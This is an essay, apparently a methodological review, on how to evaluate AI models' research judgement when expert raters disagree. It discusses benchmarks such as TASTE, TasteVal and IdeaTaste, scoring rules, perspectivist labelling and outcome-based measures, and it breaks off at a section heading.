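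Statisticians can allow for shared mistakes. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients taking five tests. Wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent biased estimates of the tests' accuracy, so the researchers recommend allowing for dependence even when it isn't certain to exist. Treating one imperfect test as perfect also caused substantial bias, and a benchmark that takes one expert's label as the truth may have the same problem.

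It is hard to know what kind of dependence to allow for. According to a summary by NIH, the US medical research agency, Dodd and Albert showed that the estimates change with the kind researchers assume, and that researchers can almost never tell from the data which assumption is right. They later found that knowing the true answer in even a small share of cases largely fixes this, but for an unverifiable task nobody has the true answers for even that small share.

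The problem is likely to be worse when the raters are language models, which share training data, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the most common answer among 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time and a simple majority vote 72.0%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The method did slightly better than a vote on one of Kohli's other datasets, but it did not recover much of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes on any of them.

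### Letting experts correct each other

The alternative is to remove mistakes before combining the experts' answers. In 1963 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an experiment with the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question separately, get feedback on what the others said, and answer again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer, related method. Each expert looks into the question and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The group then discusses it, each expert privately revises their numbers, and the organisers combine the revised numbers mathematically.

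The designers of such procedures worry about conformity. The group doesn't have to reach a consensus. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes features meant to stop people from anchoring on the first number they hear or deferring to a dominant member. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds to avoid peer pressure.

The evidence for structured discussion is fairly good. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested it on questions about natural resource management. Pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved judgements further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the protocol has helped experts predict which research findings will replicate.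 In these cases the researchers could check the experts' estimates against the true answers, so they could tell whether discussion had made the experts more accurate or only more alike. It's reasonable to hope the benefit carries over to questions without a checkable answer, but agreement alone can't confirm that it does.

### How TASTE was built

*TASTE* uses this kind of discussion to get labels for research proposals. Human judgement has to stand in for the truth here, so Baig and colleagues looked for cases where humans agree. They expected discussion to remove noise such as misreadings.

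They began with 93 human-written proposals for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Several rounds of filtering left three proposals for each of 45 questions, or 135 in total.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and assigned four of them to each question. Each researcher first worked alone, scoring every proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (what an experienced full-time researcher might propose). They also rated their confidence in their feedback on each question as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. The four then split into pairs and discussed their disagreements, with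 an hour for every five questions, before revising their own scores.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined the discussion. This is a sensible guard against conformity, because partners who were only giving way to each other would agree more with each other but no more with outsiders. The table shows the results for proposals that answered the same question. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

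| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement in agreement, from 53% to 68%, combines discussion with a filter for strong confidence. The filter alone raised agreement to 59%, while discussion alone left it at chance. Baig and colleagues also averaged confident researchers' first scores with their partners' first scores, which gave 57%. They take this as a sign that discussion adds something averaging doesn't.

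That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The 59% is based on 70 comparisons and the 68% on 58, so the nine-point difference could easily be chance. More than half of the 58 come from one researcher, whose agreement with outsiders was only about two points higher than across all of that researcher's first-round preferences. The larger gains come from six people with two to eight comparisons each.

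The *TASTE* confidence filter also gives more weight to people who often feel sure, because it can't separate a person's general confidence from their confidence in a particular judgement. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average, although a person's confidence in a particular judgement may still be informative. Six of the ten researchers supplied all of the final labels, and two of them supplied 65 of the 92. The IDEA protocol would have combined the revised scores, but each *TASTE* label is a single researcher's preference.

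Baig and colleagues included a pair only if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and put the proposals at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions, since the scores use a common scale. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Capping each proposal at ten appearances left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so for pairs that answered different questions, the team took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen outsider and checked which was higher. The labels matched the outsiders' preferences 77% of the time, on the 85 pairs that didn't tie. Baig and colleagues think this is slightly too low, because different people use the scale differently. A stricter check using only outsiders who scored both proposals gives 83%, but covers just 50 of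 the 92 pairs. The estimate falls to about 70% without the four most frequent proposals. It seems safest to treat 77% as the middle of a range from about 70% to 83%.

### The scores in August 2026

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Each model saw two proposals and the researchers' rubric, and predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 with 58%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. The average across all models was 52%.

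Each score has a margin of about ten points either way, so the ranking means little. If 19 models had guessed at random on each of the 92 pairs, we would expect the best to score about 60%. The headline scores therefore give almost no evidence that any of these models could predict the researchers' preferences. The evidence for Fable 5 is slightly stronger, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer.

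Some of the models' errors occurred because they often focused on how well a proposal answered its question. The researchers and the models had the same rubric, which included an instruction not to do this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

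The models also seemed to give novelty too little weight. Baig and colleagues separately asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel. Their answers correlated with the researchers' labels at between 0.36 and 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own overall preferences. So the models could roughly identify the more novel proposals, but their preferences didn't reflect novelty as the researchers' did. If each pair has a right answer, this is a mistake, but it could also be a disagreement about how much novelty matters.

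Showing models examples of the researchers' past ratings raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered that of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. In their justifications, models often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. Because so few people supplied the labels, a model could raise its score by learning their habits without getting better at judging research.

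### What the filters remove

After discussion, the researchers had expressed 353 preferences between proposals that answered the same question. Of these, 65 came with strong confidence, and only 19 of the 65 also had a gap of two points. The benchmark required both, so about 95% of the preferences were unsuitable.

There is a good argument for excluding pairs that experts disagree on. If other experts contradict a label half the time, we learn nothing about a model by marking it wrong for disagreeing with that label. But a score on the remaining pairs measures performance on clear cases, and people who choose research projects also have to decide close ones. In one selection round for the Fellows Program, 74 proposals competed, and many with adjacent ranks must have been hard to separate. A model could do well on *TASTE* and be no help with such close decisions. Passonneau and Carpenter make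 a related complaint that projects labelling text measure agreement on a subset and rarely check whether it represents the rest.

How much the filters lose depends on why the experts disagreed. In the discussion transcripts, 37% of the disagreements came from misreadings, unfamiliarity with earlier work, confusing text or uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its question. More careful reading, a literature search or clearer instructions might have prevented these, so the view that disagreement is error looks right for them.

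Another 23% came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as whether a technique would generalise. These questions have right answers, but an hour of discussion won't reveal them. Baig and colleagues suggest giving researchers proposals closer to their own specialities, which should help if some of them know more about the technique than others. It's much less clear that anyone made an error in the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. If a filter removes these cases, the benchmark keeps whatever weighting the confident raters happen to share.

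Baig and colleagues also collected ratings on 24 other questions. The proposals for these were based on published papers, and only four of the ten researchers took part. Agreement was much lower, and they concluded that the data were of lower quality and left them out of the benchmark. If disagreement is error, that conclusion is right. But the new proposals may have raised more questions on which good researchers differ, in which case the low agreement was an accurate result.

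## The view that disagreement reflects real differences

Baig and colleagues set aside 24 questions because the researchers who rated those proposals agreed so little. Others would have kept the data. They think competent people differ in what they value, what their work has taught them and how they read a question, so low agreement can be a result worth reporting. If six experts prefer one answer and four prefer the other, each group with good reason, a majority label discards the four opinions.

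### Where the view comes from

Much of the early argument comes from language processing, where researchers pay people to label texts, then train and test programs on the labels. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had crowdworkers and medical experts label the relation between two terms in a sentence. One sentence says that patients with severe kidney failure who use gadolinium agents show signs of a disease. Some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect". Aroyo and Welty thought both readings were reasonable, and found that most experts couldn't tell which relation the sentence expressed. The experts agreed with each other on only 30% of sentences.

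Another sentence states that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it, and the raters split. They all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The level of agreement therefore carried information about how clear each sentence was, which a single label would have lost.

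Aroyo and Welty also object to using stricter instructions to reduce disagreement. One project's guidelines told raters to treat geographical relations as fixed, so they had to count a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the chaos of Washington as placing her in Washington. Rules like this raise agreement without improving the labels.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both be right. She separates variation from errors, such as slips of attention, and cites work that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Researchers now call this approach perspectivism. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed five years of research on data labelling, use the term "consensus trap" for the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise.

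Some of these claims are stronger than necessary. Aroyo and Welty write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative", which is hard to accept for a question like whether a paper reports a control experiment. An evaluator can preserve the range of judges' opinions on some questions without believing that truth is relative for all of them.

### Three psychiatrists

Labelling sentences is very different from expert judgement, but a recent mental health study makes the same case with specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented users in distress. After practising together for 90 minutes, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria.

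Interviews afterwards suggested why agreement was so low. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert C cared most about cultural context and was the strictest of the three.

The judges differed most over "boundaries", which covers how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI. Judge C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Judge A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A's scores averaged 3.8 and C's 2.1, so the midpoint, about 3, matches neither judge's standard.

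Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold different clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve their disagreement. Chance could hardly produce such a gap over 360 replies, which is strong evidence that the differences are systematic. The evidence that they can't be reduced is weaker, because A and C were partly answering different questions. A rubric could ask whether a reply says it comes from an AI, which is close to a matter of fact, and ask separately whether it should say so. The second question would stay open, but the scores would no longer mix the two.

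Some of the statistics also make the conflict look sharper than it was. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one expert scored high, the others scored low. But a constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4, another a 3 and a third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although none of them had ranked any reply above another. Similarly, C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A scored 4, but also to 92% of all replies.

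Average disagreement was larger on replies about suicidal thoughts (0.60 points) than on replies about ADHD (0.46). A benchmark that kept only high-agreement cases would therefore tend to exclude the cases where a bad reply does the most harm.

### Scoring a model against the whole spread

The most direct alternative to a single label is to have the model predict how experts will split, and then to compare its prediction with the actual split. Suppose that 60% of experts prefer proposal A to proposal B. One model assigns a probability of 100% to A being better, and another assigns 60%.

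Accuracy can't separate these models, since A is the top answer for both and A is also the majority label. A proper scoring rule can. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the actual probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If the evaluator draws one expert at random and the model gave A a probability of p, then

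expected Brier score = 0.24 + (p − 0.6)²

The 0.24 comes from the experts' own split, and no model can avoid it.

| Probability given to A | Top answer matches the majority | Brier score against the majority label | Expected Brier score against a random expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The third column shows that the overconfident model still ranks first under a proper scoring rule if the evaluator keeps the majority label as the answer key. The evaluator therefore has to change the answer key as well as the scoring rule.

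Accuracy penalizes a model even more if it gives single answers in proportion to expert opinion. Suppose that on each of many pairs, 60% of experts choose A and 40% choose B. A model that answered in the same proportions would match a randomly chosen expert 52% of the time, while a model that always answered A would match 60% of the time. So developers who select models by accuracy will tend to get models that never give the minority answer.

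*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) scores models this way on two related tasks, judging whether a sentence follows from another sentence and whether it follows from an image. One of its measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of percentages. For the model that gives A 100%, it is 0.4. Every model matched the human spread less well on images than on text, even on images that most people had labelled neutral. But a good match doesn't show whether an answer is right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes this target, a specified spread of human opinion, from the hidden true label that methods like Dawid and Skene's try to recover.

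Measuring how experts' opinions are divided takes many raters. If experts in general were evenly divided between A and B, at least six in a random panel of ten would still prefer A 38% of the time. Aroyo and Welty found that they needed at least 15 crowdworkers per sentence before the pattern of answers stabilized. Studies with specialists often have three or four raters, which is too few to distinguish a 60/40 split from an 80/20 one.

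### Whose opinions make up the spread

A 60/40 split also doesn't show who the 40% are. They might be scattered across the profession or include every child psychiatrist on the panel. An evaluator can show which is the case by reporting results separately for each group of raters.

Narayanan's AI judge shows how much this can matter. On all four SummEval qualities, its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' average, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers' average. Narayanan also tested six sizes of the same model, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. As size increased, the average correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.55 with the experts but never exceeded about 0.05 with the crowdworkers.

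Pooling the two panels' ratings hides the difference between them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) estimated the quality of the same summaries, adjusting for how strict each rater was. For the seven largest AI judges it tested, the rank correlation with the human estimates was 0.41 when those estimates used all eight raters and 0.69 when they used only the experts. The lower correlation makes the judges look mediocre, mostly because it averages over two groups who were rating different things.

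Language models may make results by group easier to get. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that models can consistently predict a group's average judgement more accurately than human raters can, including raters from that group. The advantage is clearest over a small number of human ratings, since a few people give a noisy estimate of their own group's average. Asking the models to reason first could make their predictions less accurate, because they shifted from predicting the group's opinion towards applying a rubric.

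An evaluator who needs a single verdict can still choose openly whose opinions decide it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system that does this for offensive online comments, described in *Jury Learning* (2022). The system learns from past labels how each rater tends to judge. The user then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws raters who fit, predicts how each would label a new comment and combines the predictions. It repeats the draw many times so that the result doesn't depend on which individuals it happened to pick. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

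Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The juries they chose had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-white jurors and changed the verdict on 14% of comments. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, and the jurors' votes were predictions, though more accurate than a standard model's single verdict. An evaluator with a few experts could do the same by hand. On boundaries, two experts with A's standard would outvote one with C's, but if two had C's standard and one had A's, most of the replies that passed would fail.

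### When one rater would accept two answers

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider individual raters who think more than one answer is defensible but have to pick one. This matters because evaluators usually check AI judges against these forced choices.

Suppose that 30% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 40% think it clearly isn't, and 30% would accept either answer. If the last group splits evenly between the two answers, 45% of all raters will call the comment toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many combinations of the three groups would produce the same 45%, so nobody can work out the original groups from that figure alone.

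An AI judge run many times on the comment might match the human raters when it can list every defensible answer, with 30% yes, 40% no and 30% both. If it resolves every double answer to no when forced to choose, it then says yes 30% of the time. A second judge might never list both answers and say yes 45% of the time. Measured against the raters' forced choices, the second judge looks perfect and the first looks biased. But a moderator may want to remove anything that people could reasonably call toxic. The relevant figure is then the share of responses that include yes, which is 60% for both the human raters and the first judge, but 45% for the second.

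Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that the standard method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. This worst-case figure depends partly on simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted.

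Their advice still takes little work to follow. An evaluator can add a "maybe" option and say when to use it, or let raters tick every answer they find defensible. For existing ratings, collecting both a single choice and all defensible answers on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit. Ticking several answers may take raters more effort, and the method doesn't cover scores on a continuous scale.

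### Mistakes, and whose views count

Perspectivism can treat mistakes as real differences of opinion, because a spread of ratings includes misreadings like those among the *TASTE* researchers. If half of the experts who preferred B in the 60/40 split had misread A and would otherwise have preferred it, careful readers would split 80/20. Yet a model that predicted 80% would score 0.28, worse than the 0.24 for a model that predicted 60% and so reproduced the misreadings. Plank accepts that separating errors from real variation is an important problem and says that researchers have largely overlooked it.

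Aroyo and Welty do filter their raters. They set aside the least clear sentences, then look for people who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other individual. This should catch people who click at random, but it could also catch a lone specialist who noticed something the rest missed. It wouldn't catch the SummEval crowdworkers, since they agreed with each other.

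Perspectivists also need to explain whose views should count. Gordon and colleagues reply that a majority vote already answers this question, by giving the decision to whichever group is largest in the data. That seems right and is a reason to choose openly, but it doesn't settle whose views to include. Jafari and colleagues picked their psychiatrists for variety, with one expert per philosophy, so their panel doesn't show how common each philosophy is in the profession. A developer who sees the results first could also abuse the choice by picking the jury that rates its model most favorably. Fixing the panel in advance and publishing the separate ratings would help. Leaving the decision to one AI judge wouldn't solve the problem, because *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this collapses the disagreement into a single score again.

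Repeat ratings can help with the mistakes. If the same person rates the same items again some weeks later, the evaluator can see how much of the disagreement between people is instability within each of them. Suppose each of two experts has a settled yes-or-no view of every item but departs from it at random 10% of the time. Each will then agree with their own earlier rating on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. If their settled views were identical, they would agree with each other on 82% as well. Let s be this self-agreement and d the share of items on which their settled views differ. Then

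agreement between the experts = s − (2s − 1) × d

If the two experts agree on 66% of items, d is (0.82 − 0.66) / 0.64, or 25%. Their settled views therefore differ on 25% of items, although their ratings differ on 34%. If they agreed on 82%, they would have no stable difference to preserve, and averaging would be the right response.

The calculation needs care, because people who remember their first answer will look more stable than they are. Jafari and colleagues collected one rating per expert for each reply and criterion, so they can show that C was stricter than A overall but not which of their disagreements over particular replies would survive a second reading. (Peer reviewers, who score many papers each, are another place to look for stable differences.)

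A difference between judges can be stable and still come from a mistake. In one example from Aroyo and Welty, a sentence describes the first physician to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The medical experts marked it as stating that one causes the other, because they knew this to be true, while most of the crowdworkers saw that the sentence doesn't say so. The experts would probably give the same answer a month later. Someone would have to ask them for their reasons to find out that the answer came from their medical knowledge and not from the sentence.

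## The view that later outcomes should replace expert opinion

A fourth view is that evaluators should rely on experts' opinions as little as possible. If two experts disagree about which research idea is better, someone can carry out both and see which one works. R1 and R2, for example, could have run proposals A and C instead of discussing them. If that would take too long, evaluators can look for a part of the judgement that has a measurable result and test it.

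### Ideas before and after the work

The best reason to wait for outcomes is that experts may judge untested ideas badly. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Expert researchers had written some of the ideas, an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others, and reviewers had already scored them all as written proposals. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers about them. Another group of 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

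| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started with a clear lead over the human ideas, but their scores fell significantly more on all four measures. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, though with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

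The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. One wrote that a proposal could be worthy of any conference, but this was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers who could see the results also noticed heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with earlier methods, problems that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

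Within each group, the overall scores before the experiments hardly predicted those afterwards, with correlations of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. These correlations are limited evidence against expert opinion. With only 19 human ideas, the true correlation for that group could be above 0.5. Only one person carried out each idea, so a good idea could have failed because of poor execution. The difference between the groups is firmer evidence. A benchmark based on the scores before the experiments would have ranked the AI agent above the human researchers, and the experiments did not support that ranking.

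Si and colleagues still needed experts to score the outcome. The effectiveness score is close to a measurement because reviewers could read it off the experimental results, but the excitement score remained just as much a matter of opinion after the experiments.

### Measuring taste in computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) moves further from opinion by using tasks that a program can score. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they test the last two. Their eight tasks come from AI development. They keep these secret so that models can't train on them, but they published another that they didn't use. In the published task, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A small language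 model trains on the selection, and the score is how well the model predicts text that the researcher hasn't seen.

A model could do well on such a task by being a good programmer, so Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work. The model they are testing describes experiments and reads the reports, but can't write or run experiment code. The same coding agent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, carries out every experiment and isn't told whether a human or a model designed it. Two monitoring models check the messages, for example to keep the coding agent from offering research advice. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

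For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. At least two attempted each task. They had 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand to read about the field, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

A researcher who chooses better experiments needs less computing to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure taste with a compute multiplier:

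compute multiplier = computing hours the expert needed / computing hours the model needed

Both numbers are the hours taken to reach the same score, the lower of the two final scores. Whoever finished with that score counts as having used all 40 hours. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40 / 20, or 2. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multiplier over six attempts per task and then over tasks. Very weak and very strong models are hard to compare with the experts directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn first compare these models with other models and then convert the results.

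Opus 5.5 ranked first among the 20 models in the main comparison, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Fable 5.1 reached 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so either model could be no better than the experts. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert.

The comparison is demanding in one way, because it sets a model's average attempt against the best human attempt. But the interval for Opus 5.5 treats the human results as fixed, so it leaves out chance variation in which experts took part, which could matter with an average of three per task.

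### Why taste doubled every 3 months or every 15

Jaffe and Sherburn report that the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before then. They also calculate a performance multiplier from the final scores alone, ignoring computing time. It is 0 for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the expert's. This measure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

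Both figures come from the same experiments, but they differ because research usually gets harder as it goes on, so a small improvement in the final score can take many hours of computing. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. The table shows how three models would compare if each used all 40 hours to reach its final score.

| Model's final score (performance multiplier) | Hours the expert needed for that score | Compute multiplier |
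|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, the final score rises by a quarter while the compute multiplier quadruples. The real results show the same pattern. Between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.6, from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose by a factor of about eight, from 0.28 to 2.30.

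This may also explain part of the acceleration. As models approach the level where the experts' own progress slowed, steady gains in score correspond to more and more hours of expert work. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had ended earlier, the recent doubling time got longer, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The compute multiplier is more useful for forecasting how fast AI research will go if chips are the bottleneck. The performance multiplier is a better measure of how much the results improve, and by that measure Opus 5.5 is only 14% above the experts. Neither figure means that Opus 5.5's ideas are 2.3 times as good as the experts' ideas.

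### What a task with a score leaves out

TasteVal makes it possible to verify part of a judgement that otherwise couldn't be checked, but only on tasks that come with a score, and most research doesn't. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method and the running scores on four tasks. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts didn't repeat the tasks under these conditions, so their performance might have fallen just as much. Still, the main results probably depend a good deal on clear feedback.

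The tasks also may not reward original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final solutions by how much they departed from published work, and it found none with a component new to the literature. But the human experts' solutions had no new components either, and 72% of them combined existing methods. These results make it hard to tell whether the models lack original ideas or whether such ideas are of little use with 40 hours on one chip.

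The largest omission is the choice of problem. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 did better than Snyder's papers on research design, but they mostly did worse on the importance of the question.

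The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were important, so Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful target in this field. The verdict on design is also an opinion, because nobody carried out the studies, but researchers could in principle test a design by using it. It's unclear what result would show that one question about politics was more important than another.

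### What researchers went on to do

*IdeaTaste* compares the proposals with papers published later in the same field, so no one has to carry the proposals out. A language model summarises each proposal and paper in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model then checks how many parts of each 2026 paper appear in similar proposals, with rarer matches counting for more. The human level, which is how well the 2026 papers match each other, is only 11% to 14%, depending on the field.

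On average, the models reached 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. Their proposals matched the papers on problem and motivation much more often than on approach. For example, one 2026 paper adapted an AI model to a changing environment by updating a small addition to its weights. A proposal on the same problem kept the weights fixed and had the model look up stored observations. That proposal counts as a mismatch on approach, but this doesn't show that it would have worked less well.

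*IdeaTaste* recognises this problem and uses expert opinion to check it. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which were which. They scored expected success from 0 to 100, giving the papers 71, the proposals that matched a paper 54, and the proposals that matched none 47. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. That may be true on average, but the two groups of proposals had nearly the same overall rating (39 and 38). The blinding was also poor, since 86% of the reviews of proposals identified them as AI-written.

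The comparison between models casts more doubt on the matching score. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. Yet in the machine learning systems setting, it matched only 0.9% of ideas, compared with 6.0% for Llama 4 Scout. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals per model, but such a large difference suggests that matching what a field does next and having good ideas are separate abilities.

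### Citations and publication decisions

Citations are a more common measure of a paper's success. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) calls the citation count a "community verdict" and uses it to train a model to judge ideas. Each training example contains the titles and abstracts of two papers, with a label showing which has more citations relative to what is normal for such papers. The trained model then rewards a second model for proposing ideas that the first predicts will have a high impact.

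A citation count is useful because it combines the choices of many researchers who had a use for the work. But it also depends on how popular the topic is. If the number of people working on a topic doubles, a paper on it has about twice as many potential readers, though the paper is no better. Measuring how fast a paper gathers citations gives a result sooner but may make this problem worse, because methods that others can use immediately are cited sooner than ideas that take years to absorb. A model that learns to propose highly cited ideas could improve its score just by choosing popular topics.

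In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) add that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They train models on publication decisions instead. They argue that individual reviewers agree little, but a field makes thousands of decisions over many years, so the noise should largely cancel out. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, then trained models to predict a paper's tier from a short pitch that left out the methods, results and authors.

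In management research, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, the study's best model was right 59.2% of the time. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. A majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. These experts agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.047), although they agreed somewhat more on which pitches were better than others.

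The model's higher accuracy does not show that it judges research better than the editors do. The model had trained on 4,479 examples of the labels it had to predict. The editors were rating ideas, while a paper's tier also depends on its methods and results, which the pitch left out. A second panel, of 174 junior researchers, supports this reading. With about 21 ratings per pitch, its majority vote was right only 40.8% of the time. Combining that many ratings should remove most of the rater noise, so the remaining error probably reflects a difference between what the raters thought was good and what gets a paper into a top journal.

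The model may have learned partly from the wording of the pitches. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to short statements of their ideas, one small model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, though a larger model's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. Standards also change over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 was 46.7% accurate on recent papers and put too many of them in the top tier, while the same model trained on recent papers was 58.3% accurate.

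More fundamentally, publication decisions are themselves expert opinions. Editors and reviewers accepted the papers, and other experts ranked the journals. Combining thousands of decisions reduces noise but keeps any bias that the field shares. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a journal's tier is a proxy for how a field evaluates work rather than a measure of merit, and they warn that models trained on it may inherit a preference for incremental research.

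### Ideas that nobody tried

Citations and publication decisions exist only for work that someone has done. Suppose a panel picks 10 proposals out of 100 and 8 of them succeed. If 72 of the other 90 would also have succeeded, the panel did no better than chance, but the outcomes of the 10 it picked can't show whether they would have.

The solution is to carry out a random sample of ideas, including ones that experts dislike. Si and colleagues came close to this by assigning ideas at random, but their 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work. Few evaluators can commit that much time, and some research takes ten years to prove useful.

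### Checking one outcome against another

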